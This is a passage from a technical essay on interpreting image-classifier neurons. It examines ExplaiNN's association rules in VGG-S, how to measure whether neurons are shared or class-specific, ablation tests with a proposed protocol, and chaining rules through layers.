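| c | 97 | 96 | 98 | 95 | 97% | 25% |

The last two columns are the confidences of the rule from husky to the neuron and of the reverse rule.

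Neuron c has the highest "on given husky", but it activates for nearly every image, including buses. Of the 386 images that activate it, 97 (25%) are huskies. Huskies make up the same share of the table, so knowing that c is on doesn't help us tell whether an image shows a husky. Neuron b is the most specific, since 88 of the 103 images that activate it are huskies.

Neuron a scores only 48% because malamute images activate it almost as often as husky images do. The two breeds account for 187 of the 196 images that activate it, or 95%. They also account for 95% of the images that activate neuron b, but only 10% of malamute images activate b. A neuron therefore counts as shared only if most images of each class in the group activate it and most of the images that activate it come from the group.

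ExplaiNN's description length sorts these three neurons correctly. It favours the rules {husky, malamute} → {a} and {husky} → {b}, and gives c no rule because a head with all four labels would cover the whole table and save no bits. But ExplaiNN selects candidate head labels using only "on given class", so specificity affects the result only through the number of bits saved.

"Husky given on" also depends on how many images each class has. With 1,000 huskies and 100 images of each other class, c would score 77% without behaving any differently. The classes should have equal numbers of images, or the calculation should use the percentage of each class that activates the neuron instead of raw counts.

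The two frequencies can differ far more in a real network. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, recorded AlexNet's activations for 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. For one neuron in the first fully connected layer, 59 of the 60 photographs with the strongest activations showed Monarch butterflies, so the neuron looks like a butterfly detector. At ExplaiNN's threshold of zero, the neuron is on for 94% of the Monarch photographs but also for about 17% of all the photographs, and Monarchs make up just under 1% of the photographs that activate it.

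A rule from Monarch to this neuron would still save over 2,000 bits by the published formula, because 94% is so much higher than 17%. The rule would correctly record an association, but the neuron is not specific to Monarchs. Raising the threshold improves specificity but reduces coverage, as those top 60 photographs include only 5% of the Monarchs. Specific neurons were rare even by the lenient standard of the top 60. Gale and colleagues sampled 2,239 neurons in AlexNet's second fully connected layer and found only 14 for which more than 90% of those photographs came from one class.

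### Huskies, red beaks and arches

In VGG-S, Fischer and colleagues found one group of FC7 neurons shared by huskies and malamutes, and separate groups for each breed. They describe the prototype for the shared group as showing the black and white fur and the head and ear shapes common to both breeds. The malamute prototypes show fluffier fur. In the text, they describe the husky prototypes as having pointier ears, and in the caption, as having a sharper, more defined head.

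The paper and its supplement, *Exploring the Inner Life of Neural Networks with Robust Rules*, give many more examples. The ones in the table below come from VGG-S, except the curly-coated dogs, which come from GoogLeNet.

| Classes in the head | Trait that Fischer and colleagues see in the prototype |
|---|---|
| Red-breasted merganser, redshank, oystercatcher | Red beak surrounded by blackish feathers |
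| Viaduct, triumphal arch | Arches |
| Tusker, Indian elephant, African elephant | Head and tusks |
| Curly-coated retriever, Chesapeake Bay retriever, Irish water spaniel, poodle | Curly coat |
| Red fox, lesser panda | Shape and red colour of the ears |
| Tiger beetle, damselfly | Insect legs and a shiny turquoise body |
| Jackfruit, squirrel monkey | Round shape and a distinct pattern |
| Fire salamander | Yellow patches on black skin |
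| Agaric | Red cap with white dots |

The red beaks are a more informative example than the elephants, because the three birds belong to different families and have little else in common. A tusker is usually an elephant, so the neurons shared among the three elephant classes may reflect overlapping labels as much as a trait that the network has generalised.

In another of the supplement's examples, the interpretation seems to come from the name of the class. The prototype for the class sorrel is described as the plant's typical leaf with red veins, but in ImageNet, sorrel is a reddish-brown horse. The rule itself may still be sound, and its two neurons may respond to something about these horses.

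A class can also appear in several multi-label heads. The supplement gives the black grouse as an example and suggests that each group of neurons contributes only part of the information, such as a pattern, a patch of colour, or a coloured leg or beak. If so, a combination of shared traits could be enough to identify a class, even if it has no neurons of its own.

Meynen and colleagues found similar sharing among convolutional filters. Two filters in ResNet50 responded to patches from Siberian huskies, Alaskan malamutes, Eskimo dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain dogs. A pair in VGG16 responded to patches from cardoons, globe artichokes, pineapples, figs, sea anemones and bees. A third pair responded mostly to patches showing fish, but also to two patches from ambulances.

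They also present filters specific to one class, including one for Tibetan terriers and one for Bernese dogs. For each, they show a weighted average of the patches from that class. This average can show what the filter responds to within the class, but it cannot establish that the filter is specific because it leaves out every other class.

### Neurons that respond to families of classes

Earlier work had already found neurons that respond to whole families of classes. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, arranged ImageNet's classes in the hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words in which, for example, birds come under vertebrates. For a group of classes G, they scored each filter by

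R = (lower quartile of its responses to images in G) / (upper quartile of its responses to all other images)

A value above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's images produce a stronger response than three quarters of the remaining images do. This score uses the strength of the response, unlike a count of how often a filter is on or off. In GoogLeNet, no filter in an early layer singled out wheeled vehicles, but some in a later layer did.

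Several of these vehicle filters also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that both groups share. Alsallakh and colleagues found that shape, pose and background often distinguish groups in the hierarchy, whereas colours and some textures recur in classes from unrelated groups. This makes ExplaiNN's odder pairs more plausible, since the red fox and the lesser panda share a colour, and the jackfruit and the squirrel monkey share a pattern. However, no filter responded much more strongly to devices, which vary widely in appearance, than to everything else.

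Something similar seems to hold for transformers. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) measured how often each class used each neuron in the model ViT-B-16 and found that classes with similar meanings had similar patterns of use. The comparison started from only three randomly chosen classes, so it gives little idea of how common exceptions are.

The split between common and specialised neurons can even arise without class labels. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, studied a convolutional network that they had trained only to remove noise from ImageNet pictures. They averaged each filter's map in the network's middle block and measured how widely the filter was active across n images:

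(c₁ + … + cₙ)² / (n × (c₁² + … + cₙ²))

Here cᵢ is the filter's average output for image i. If a filter responds equally strongly to 10% of the images and not at all to the rest, the value is 0.1. The 512 filters fell roughly into two groups, those active for most images and those active for only a few. The specialised ones included filters for dog faces, a bird on a branch and regular grids.

When Kadkhodaie and colleagues grouped images by their activations, the groups only partly matched ImageNet's classes. Dogs were grouped by pose instead of breed, and one group combined dogs and athletes on grass. A rule miner that starts from class labels would describe a neuron that responds to one of these poses as shared by many breeds. That description would be accurate, but the neuron might not help the network recognise any of those breeds.

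### Several rules for one class

A class can contain visually different kinds of object. Fischer and colleagues found three rules associated with Great Danes, and the prototype for each shows a different fur colour and pattern. A prototype for the whole class mixes the three and is hard to interpret.

Rules about kinds within a class should have low confidence, even when they are important. If each colour accounts for a third of the Great Dane photographs, and a group of neurons responds to only one colour, then the rule from Great Dane to that group has a confidence of about 1/3. Setting ExplaiNN's confidence threshold θ to 0.5 to save time would therefore remove the rules for all three colours.

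Three rules could also describe three parts of the same dog. The activation table can help distinguish parts from coat colours. Suppose each group is on in a third of the Great Dane photographs. If the groups were independent, any two would be on together in about a ninth of the photographs. Groups that stood for different coat colours would hardly ever be on together, while groups that stood for parts that usually appear together would coincide much more often. Fischer and colleagues based their interpretation on the prototypes, but this count would test it without anyone judging a picture.

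Alsallakh and colleagues similarly correlated the network's responses to images within one class. The mushroom class split into blocks of similar images, one of which contained red mushrooms. For strawberries, the four most relevant filters in an intermediate layer responded respectively to red objects, dotted objects, objects with bumps and natural objects with a triangular shape. Unripe strawberries did not activate the filter for red and were often misclassified, so the absence of one trait can also separate some members of a class from the others.

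A small experiment in *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026) suggests how neurons might come to specialise within a class. Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons on noisy artificial data containing 30 patterns divided between two classes. During training, the patterns that already activated a neuron strongly came to activate it more, while other patterns of the same class activated it less. Some neurons ended up separating patterns within a class more sharply than they separated the two classes.

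This happened only with several hidden neurons, a nonlinear activation function such as ReLU, and enough noise. Without any one of these, the neurons separated only the two classes, and accuracy was about 80%. Dividing up a class therefore seems to help the network classify it. The random starting weights determined which patterns each neuron responded to most strongly. If the same process operates in VGG-S, retraining could assign the Great Danes' colours to different neurons. Peiffer and colleagues tested only simple data and small networks, so their results make the Great Dane interpretation more plausible but do not confirm it.

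### How the choice of classes changes the result

Whether a neuron counts as shared or specific depends on which classes are in the table. If the earlier example had no malamutes, 95 of the 104 remaining images that activate neuron a would be huskies, and "husky given on" would rise from 48% to 91%. The neuron would then look husky-specific, even though malamutes also activate it.

Leaving classes out of the table can also hide the fact that a neuron responds to a background. Huskies and malamutes often appear in snow, so neuron a might respond to the snow rather than the dogs. Images of snowploughs would reveal this far better than images of pugs or buses. If a came on for 90 of 100 snowploughs, the share of the images that activate it that show either breed would fall from 95% to 65%. A good table therefore includes classes that have the same surroundings as the class of interest but not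 the object itself.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) investigated such dependence in two networks. It scored the neurons relevant to ImageNet's ox class by how well they matched valid and spurious concepts. It then generated pictures of the spurious concepts and checked whether the network's ox score could still distinguish them from real ox photographs. The separation got worse, especially when a picture combined several spurious concepts. Some neurons linked to a class may respond to what tends to surround the object.

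*QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier whose classes share features by design. It averages each filter's map to get one number, called a feature, and each class's score is the sum of five features. For a dataset of 200 bird species, it uses 50 features, so each one is used for 20 species on average. No two species have the same five, but similar species can have four in common. The bronzed cowbird and the shiny cowbird, for example, differ in a single feature, which detects the bronzed cowbird's red eye. The classifier reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for an ordinary ResNet50.

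This network's design removes the need to infer from counts which features two classes share, but it does not establish what those features mean. In the comparison of the two cowbirds, a red eye raised the relevant feature by almost four times its average value. Across all 200 species, the feature did not clearly indicate a red eye, because it also responds to other traits in less similar birds. Norrenbrock and colleagues call it locally monosemantic and globally polysemantic, but they examined only this feature and describe the evidence as anecdotal. If the pattern is common, the trait a feature appears to represent in huskies and malamutes may also apply to other sled dogs but not to a distant class in the same head.

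They also measured how specific features are in general. For each feature, they calculated the largest share of its total activation that comes from a single class. They then averaged these shares over all features and subtracted the result from 1. With on/off data, a feature's largest share would be its highest "class given on". They compared two published sets of ResNet50 weights trained on ImageNet. The older set scored 99.4% and the newer one 92.6%, so the top class accounts for an average of 0.6% of a feature's activation in the older network and 7.4% in the newer one.

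With the newer weights, a classifier using an average of 1.1 features per class could still reach 66% accuracy on ImageNet. Two networks with the same architecture and the same classes can therefore differ greatly in how much their classes share features. Even if someone measured the proportion of shared neurons in VGG-S, the result would not apply to other classifiers.

### Checking that a shared neuron detects one trait

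A multi-label head shows that the same neurons are active for several classes, but the cause may differ between classes, as with polysemantic neurons. The filters that Meynen and colleagues found for cardoons, pineapples and sea anemones might detect one trait, perhaps a cluster of spikes radiating from a centre. Bees may activate these filters only because they often sit on flowers of that shape. A trait shared by fish and ambulances is harder to identify.

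*VITAL* (2025) lists filters that respond to unlikely pairs, such as burritos and dog bodies, mattresses and race cars, and abacuses and bell peppers. Abacus beads and peppers are both round, shiny and brightly coloured, but this does not show that the filter responds to those properties.

Fischer later worked on a test that does not rely on describing pictures. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, reasoned that if two classes activate a filter through the same trait, they should do so through the same inputs from the previous layer. For each class t, they computed the average contribution rᵢ(t) of every filter i in the previous layer. They then compared the two lists of contributions by their cosine similarity:

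similarity = Σ rᵢ(t₁) rᵢ(t₂) / (√(Σ rᵢ(t₁)²) × √(Σ rᵢ(t₂)²))

When a fully connected neuron is on, each input contributes its value multiplied by its weight, so the test would be easy to apply to the FC7 neurons in ExplaiNN's rules. Suppose a neuron has three inputs, which contribute 3, 2 and 0 on average for huskies and 2, 3 and 0 for malamutes. The cosine similarity is 12/13, or 0.92, which suggests a common trait. If a third class activates the neuron with contributions of 0, 1 and 3, its similarity to huskies is only 0.18. The on/off table would not show this difference, because the neuron is on for all three classes.

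Hesse and colleagues applied the test to the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 and treated a filter as polysemantic if the similarity was below 0.5. Their main example is a filter that responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, with a similarity of 0.47. With a slightly lower cut-off, this filter would not have counted as polysemantic, so the similarity is more informative than the yes-or-no label.

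They also made two copies of each polysemantic filter, one for each class, and removed from each copy the inputs that mattered mainly to the other class. On photographs they had not used for the split, the copies' activations averaged 114% and 125% of the original's for their own class, and −9% and −21% for the other. Images of the two classes had evidently activated the same filter through largely separate inputs rather than a shared trait.

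### How often the interpretations are right

The few dozen published examples are not enough to estimate what share of ExplaiNN's rules describe a recognisable trait, especially as the supplement focuses on rules with several neurons in the tail. Fischer and colleagues do not report how many heads have one label and how many have several, so the examples are also not enough to estimate how much sharing there is in VGG-S.

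Selected examples can be much clearer than a typical case from a random sample. Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 pictures for each of 2,048 randomly chosen neurons in AlexNet's first fully connected layer and asked people whether the pictures had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the participants said yes for only 3.1% of these neurons, compared with 59.3% of the output neurons. The 3.1% figure can't be applied directly to ExplaiNN's rules, because the pictures were for single neurons and the participants had to answer no if they saw only a common colour, shape or texture, which would exclude traits such as the fire salamander's yellow patches.

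A fair estimate of the success rate for ExplaiNN's rules would start with a random sample of, say, 100 rules. People who had not seen the labels would describe each rule's trait, and others would use the description to predict which new photographs activate the rule's neurons. If 60 of the 100 descriptions worked, the success rate for all the rules would probably be between 50% and 70%.

Part of the claim can be tested without pictures. ImageNet has roughly 120 dog classes, so two classes drawn at random are both dogs only 1.4% of the time. If both labels in two-label heads were dogs much more often than that, and the same held for birds, buildings and other WordNet groups, the sharing would clearly follow similarities between classes. Counting these pairs over the complete rule set would also show how typical the jackfruit and the squirrel monkey are.

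## Testing whether the neurons found matter to the class

A group of neurons can be on for almost every husky without the network needing it to recognise huskies. To test whether the network needed the neurons in the rules, Fischer and colleagues cut connections in VGG-S. For each ImageNet class, they took every rule with that class in its head and zeroed the weights from the rules' FC7 neurons to the class score. They measured how often the network still recognised the class, then did the same after cutting an equal number of randomly chosen weights leading to that class.

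In every class, cutting off the rule neurons reduced accuracy much more than cutting the random weights did, and in most classes it reduced accuracy to zero. The network often predicted a closely related class instead, such as spotted salamander for fire salamander, dumbbell for barbell, or monastery for palace. Fischer and colleagues take this as evidence that the rules capture information necessary for classification.

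The size of the effect is hard to judge. The paper doesn't give the number of weights cut per class, and an accuracy of zero would mean more after cutting five weights than after cutting 500. For the random cuts, it shows only the 90% quantile of the accuracies. Nine in ten random cuts left accuracy at or below that level, so the comparison is with one of the mildest. A low quantile, such as 5%, would show how rarely a random cut does comparable damage.

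### How cutting weights changes a class score

The score of class c is

s_c = b_c + Σ over j of w_cj a_j

where a_j is the output of FC7 neuron j, w_cj is its weight to the class, and b_c is a constant. Each product w_cj a_j is the neuron's contribution. If the neuron is on and its weight is positive, setting that weight to zero must lower the score.

Suppose a photograph of a husky produces these invented contributions:

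| Source | Husky | Malamute | Snowplough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons shared by both breeds | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Husky-specific neurons | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All other neurons | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Score** | **11** | **9** | **6** |

Cutting the weights from the first two groups of neurons to the husky score lowers that score from 11 to 4, and the network then predicts a malamute. If those two groups contain five neurons in total, cutting five random weights would be a very weak comparison. The 4,096 contributions to the husky score average 11/4,096, so cutting five at random would lower the score by only about 0.013 on average.

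Training tends to make the contributions of rule neurons positive. For an image of class c, a step of gradient descent on the usual loss changes w_cj by η(1 − p_c)a_j, where η is the step size and p_c is the probability the network assigns to c. For an image of any other class, the change is −ηp_c a_j. A neuron that is on mainly for class c therefore tends to end up with a positive weight to c, so almost any method that picks neurons associated with a class would beat random weights in this test.

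The related classes that the network chose are also less informative than they seem. The cut leaves the malamute score at 9, including the 4 points from the shared neurons. Switching off the neurons themselves would affect every class:

| Intervention | Husky | Malamute | Snowplough | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 9 | 6 | Husky |
| Cut both groups' weights to husky | 4 | 9 | 6 | Malamute |
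| Switch off both groups | 4 | 5 | 6 | Snowplough |
| Switch off the shared neurons | 7 | 5 | 6 | Husky |
| Switch off the husky-specific neurons | 8 | 9 | 6 | Malamute |

Cutting weights to one class cannot reveal whether the neurons matter to other classes, because the other scores stay the same.

### Comparing with the largest contributions

A stronger test would compare the rule neurons with the FC7 neurons whose weights contribute most to the class. Each neuron's contribution would be its weight to the class multiplied by its average output over that class's training images. One would then cut the weights with the largest contributions, using as many as there are rule neurons. This would lower the average class score by the sum of the contributions removed, so cutting no other set of the same size could lower it further. If five rule neurons contributed 7 points, the rules would have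 found nearly the most important neurons if the top five contributed 8, but would have missed most of the important ones if the top five contributed 20.

Work on another network suggests that the two sets could differ. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each filter in ResNet-50 contributed to the network's top class score. They grouped filters that contributed together and, for comparison, filters that were active together. They needed to switch off fewer filters to destroy accuracy on the target class when they chose them by contribution than when they chose them by activation. For the black widow class, switching off 2% of the filters greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. They also point out that a highly active filter may lower the score, which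 an on/off table cannot show.

### Damage per filter

Meynen and colleagues switched off whole filters in the last convolutional layer by setting their activation maps to zero. For each class, they switched off the filters in that class's rules and measured accuracy on that class. They compared the result with switching off random filters and filters chosen by an earlier method, introduced in *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars, 2017). The earlier method predicts each class from a weighted sum of filter responses, constrained so that most weights are zero, and keeps the filters with nonzero weights.

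The table shows results averaged over all classes. The points lost per filter are the drop in accuracy divided by the average number of filters switched off.

| Filters chosen by | VGG16: filters off | VGG16: accuracy | VGG16: points lost per filter | ResNet50: filters off | ResNet50: accuracy | ResNet50: points lost per filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None switched off | 0 | 71.59% | – | 0 | 76.13% | – |
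| Rules, 5 filters per patch | 6.79 | 55.17% | 2.4 | 6.79 | 71.11% | 0.74 |
| Rules, 10 filters per patch | 10.20 | 45.67% | 2.5 | 10.20 | 68.63% | 0.74 |
| Rules, 25 filters per patch | 8.80 | 53.91% | 2.0 | 8.80 | 71.26% | 0.55 |
| Earlier method | 5.40 | 50.53% | 3.9 | 5.44 | 69.74% | 1.17 |
| Random | 10.00 | 71.39% | 0.02 | 10.00 | 76.08% | 0.005 |

Meynen and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was lowest in both networks when they switched off the filters found by their rules with 10 filters per patch. But they switched off almost twice as many filters with these rules as with the earlier method, and the earlier method reduced accuracy by over 50% more per filter.

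Average damage per filter can favour smaller sets, because switching off the first few filters often causes most of the damage. The rules with 5 filters per patch avoid this problem, since they switched off more filters than the earlier method and still did less damage in both networks. A sparse sum, like Prophecy's decision trees, is unlikely to include two filters that respond alike. The earlier method may therefore be better at finding a few filters that matter, while rules may be better at showing which filters act as a group.

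The effects are smaller in ResNet50 partly because its last convolutional layer has 2,048 filters, compared with 512 in VGG16. Ten filters are about 2% of the layer in VGG16 and 0.5% in ResNet50. With the rules that use 10 filters per patch, switching off each 1% of the layer led to a drop of about 13 points in VGG16 and 15 in ResNet50.

In the published table, the average number of filters for each of the three versions of the rule method is identical to two decimal places in both networks. That is unlikely for networks with such different layers, so one set may be a copying error, which would make the per-filter results for that network wrong.

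### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter has been in dispute since 2018. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference with a class selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average output for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. For a filter, they first averaged its outputs over the feature map. The index is 0 if the average is the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. The invented neurons E and F, which looked identical after binarising, score 0.96 and 0.83.

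A neuron can have a high index even if several classes activate it. Suppose a neuron averages 4 for each of seven dog breeds and 0 for ImageNet's other 993 classes. Then μ_rest is 24/999, or 0.024, and the index is 0.99. So the dispute over selective neurons also covers neurons that a few classes share.

Morcos and colleagues switched off one neuron or filter at a time and measured the network's loss over all test images. In a network for MNIST, a neuron's selectivity for a class was almost unrelated to how much the loss rose, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so selective filters tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective neurons might even harm a network, and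 that studying them might mislead researchers.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* that switching off one filter can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average. One filter in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Switching it off lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. When classes are equally common, a fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by 0.06 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, getting every image of one class wrong could lower the average by at most 0.1 points.

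Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more selective filters does less damage to overall accuracy. But removing a more selective filter tended to have a larger effect on the class it affected most. The largest of 365 changes, one per class, will be above zero partly by chance, so they also removed random combinations of filters as a control. Removing single filters had larger effects on particular classes than the control did.

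Selectivity is still an imperfect guide to which class will be damaged most. A simple classifier given each filter's selectivity for all 365 classes correctly predicted the most damaged class for 38% of filters, compared with about 0.3% for guessing.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) extended the per-class approach to groups of filters. They tested how well a VGG-16 trained on places could distinguish one class from all the others, a task on which guessing scores 50%. For ski resorts, switching off the four most important filters lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy across the 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The four filters detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other kinds of place, so recognizing a class can depend heavily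 on traits it shares with others.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked whether networks need to learn selective filters. They trained networks with an extra loss term that rewarded or penalised selectivity. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by roughly two percentage points. In a ResNet18 trained on a small version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over two percentage points. Increasing selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tested.

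These results are compatible with the per-class experiments. A network trained without selective filters can learn another way to recognise bedrooms, but the AlexNet that Zhou and colleagues studied relied on its bed filter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selective neurons in early and intermediate layers mattered much more during the first few passes through the data than later, which suggests that this reliance can change during training. ExplaiNN concerns what a finished network uses, so per-class ablation is the more relevant test.

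Leavitt and Morcos also warn that switching off one neuron can have little effect if others carry the same information. This is especially a concern for VGG-S, because Chatfield and colleagues trained its fully connected layers with dropout. When Zhou and colleagues added dropout to a convolutional layer, information about classes spread over more filters, and single filters mattered less. Switching off whole tails therefore makes more sense for FC7 than switching off single neurons.

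### Shared neurons, large weights and selective neurons in 2026

The audio study *What Do Neurons Listen To?* tested shared neurons by switching off 22 that the model used for both angry and happy speech. Accuracy fell for both emotions and changed little for the others, while switching off 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This is what one would expect if the shared neurons mattered to both classes.

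The same experiment with music gave a less clear result. The model originally recognised all the classical and jazz recordings correctly. Switching off 26 neurons shared by these two genres reportedly improved recognition of country and pop, apparently because those neurons had caused some mistakes. Switching off random neurons had no effect. Damage can go unnoticed when accuracy is 100%, because the correct class's score can fall a long way before any prediction changes. Reporting how far that score is ahead of the next highest would help.

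In this model of 36,864 neurons, the random sets matched the shared ones only in number. One could instead match them by the size of their weights. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, found that size is a poor guide to which weights matter. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight. On CIFAR-10, just over 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also among the tenth that affected accuracy most, compared with 10% expected by chance. Large weights did matter as a group, however. Adding the same small amount to the largest tenth in a ResNet-18 reduced accuracy by 45 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth.

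Chen and colleagues caution that removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes their ranking of important weights less reliable. Their results still support comparing rule neurons by contribution, which combines the weight with the neuron's output.

The neurons that respond selectively to a feature may not be the ones that most affect a model's output. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, Singh and Krishna (2026) studied a model that fills in hidden parts of radar images, and tried to repair the damage caused by speckle, a grainy kind of noise. Resetting 36 speckle-selective neurons to their noise-free values made the result slightly worse. Resetting 64 other neurons, chosen by their estimated effect on the output, recovered 44.1% of the lost quality. Most of this gain remained when the selective neurons were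 kept at their noisy values.

The neurons in this case differ from those in ExplaiNN's test because they responded to noise rather than to a class, and none fed directly into a class score. In FC7, training ties a neuron's weights to the classes that activate it. Rules between hidden layers lack this direct link, so they need an ablation test more than rules for FC7 do.

### A test protocol

A better test of ExplaiNN's rules would use the following steps.

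1. **Use separate images.** Mine the rules and choose the controls on training images, then measure the effects on others. Bau and colleagues ranked filters on training images and tested them on a validation set. ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points. The average change in scores should be reported too.

2. **Switch off neurons and recalculate every score.** This reveals effects on other classes, which cutting weights to one class cannot. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for many parts of a network. For a ReLU neuron, zero at least means "off", but a neuron that is nearly always on may rarely take that value. A second run could set each neuron to its average output. Morcos and colleagues found that using averages did more damage than zeros, so the choice can affect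 the result.

3. **Match the controls.** Controls should come from the same layer and contain the same number of neurons. Some should also be on as often for the class and have similar weights to it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) matches weights by sorting each matrix into ten groups by absolute size and drawing the same number from each group. For class scores, the sign must match too, because removing a negative weight raises the score. The largest contributions would show how much damage is possible with that number of neurons.

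4. **Draw many random sets.** A few may include neurons that the network depends on heavily, as happened in the language-model experiments in *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026). With 320 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/321. Testing 1,000 classes separately at an overall level of 0.05 could require a p-value of 0.00005, and therefore 19,999 random sets per class. This is feasible for FC7, since one can save its outputs once and recalculate only the class scores. A single test across all classes would need far fewer.

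5. **Test each class against its own controls.** In a small network for handwritten digits, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* reports that removing random neurons harmed recognition of 7s most and 3s least. An average over classes could therefore make neurons for a fragile class look unusually important.

6. **Test shared and class-specific neurons separately.** Switching off husky-specific neurons should make the network mistake more huskies for malamutes, while malamutes should be largely unaffected. Switching off the shared neurons may leave the order of the two breeds unchanged, as in the invented example, where the husky's lead over the snowplough shrinks from 5 points to 1. For shared neurons, one should therefore count either breed as a correct answer and check whether more huskies and malamutes end up in other classes.

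7. **Check for substitutes.** If switching off a group has no effect, other neurons may be doing the same work. One can switch off all the rule neurons for a class together, then try the reverse and keep only those neurons. When Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 most important of 512 filters for ski resorts, accuracy fell by just 3.7 points, to 77.7%, so those filters were nearly sufficient for recognising the class.

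## Following rules from the class back through the layers

Ablating FC7 neurons can show whether a class depends on them, but not which earlier neurons those FC7 neurons depend on. To trace information further back, Fischer and colleagues chained rules through VGG-S, from the class labels to FC7, then to FC6 and finally to CONV5, the last convolutional layer. At each step, they used the tails from the previous step as the heads of the new rules.

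They published two of the resulting chains, each as a series of prototypes without confidences.

### Totem poles and dogs seen from the side

In the chain for totem poles, the FC7 and FC6 prototypes resemble the carved animals on the poles. At CONV5, the chain splits into groups from different filters, whose prototypes show parts of the object. Some show thin or thick vertical shapes, while others show a roof-like structure with animal shapes and eyes, like those often found at the top of a pole.

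The other chain starts from nine dog breeds, including the borzoi, saluki and Scottish deerhound. Its FC7 and FC6 prototypes show animals from the side. The CONV5 groups seem to respond to paws, pairs of front and hind legs, dog faces, clouds, and horizontal edges that could be a dog's back. Fischer and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting, because side-on photographs of dogs are common in the training data.

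The chain suggests that the network relies on a side-on pose. It doesn't establish overfitting, which usually means that a network does worse on new images than on those it was trained on, because new photographs from the same sources would probably include as many side views. The pose may even be useful, since many of the nine breeds are tall, slender hounds whose long legs are easiest to see from the side. Comparing the network's accuracy on side-on and head-on photographs of these breeds would show how much it depends on the pose.

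### What would show that layers combine parts

Fischer and colleagues take their results as evidence of compositionality. A network is compositional if its later neurons respond to whole objects because earlier neurons respond to the parts, and if it uses the same parts for several objects. For example, a group of neurons for cars might depend on earlier groups for wheels and windows, and a group for bicycles might depend on the same wheel group.

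Switching off the wheel neurons should then weaken both the car group and the bicycle group. Nobody seems to have run such a test on ExplaiNN's chains. The published ablation cut only the weights from FC7 to the class scores, so co-occurrence is the only evidence for the links from FC7 to FC6 and from FC6 to CONV5.

The pictures only partly support the claim. In both chains, the FC7 and FC6 prototypes show much the same thing, so the only visible step from parts to a whole is between CONV5 and FC6.

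The chains also make reuse of parts hard to see, because ExplaiNN puts each neuron in at most one tail. It therefore cannot list the same FC6 neurons separately under two FC7 groups, and the chains can look like separate branches even if the network shares parts widely.

### Why two strong links can make an empty chain

Suppose a class X has 100 images. Group Y is on in 80 of them and in 1,000 images overall, and group Z is on in 800 of those 1,000. The rules X → Y and Y → Z then both have a confidence of 80%, but the counts could still look like this:

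| Images with Y on | Z on | Z off |
|---|---|---|
| In class X | 0 | 80 |
| In other classes | 800 | 120 |

Z is off in every class image that activates Y, so the chain X → Y → Z describes no image of the class. Multiplying the confidences gives 64%, which would be correct only if Z were as common among the 80 class images as among all 1,000 images with Y on.

Write c₁ and c₂ for the confidences of the two rules. The share of class images in which both Y and Z are on is at least

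c₁ − (1 − c₂) × n(Y)/n(X)

In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which doesn't guarantee that any class image has both groups on. If the second confidence were 95%, the result would be 0.3, so at least 30 of the 100 class images would have both on.

The guarantee weakens as Y becomes more common relative to the class. If Y is on in 80% of an ImageNet class and 20% of all photographs, Y is on in about 200 times as many images as the class contains. The second rule then needs a confidence above 99.6% to guarantee anything about the class.

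Robust rules add another complication because a group can have different thresholds as a tail and as a head. For example, a group of five neurons might count as on in the first rule when at least three are on, but in the second when any one is on. The group is then on for different sets of images in the two rules, even though its neurons are the same.

These problems are easy to check for because a single pass through the network produces the activations of every layer. One can count how many images of the class activate every group in the chain and compare this with the count for images of other classes.

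### Measuring influence with NeurFlow

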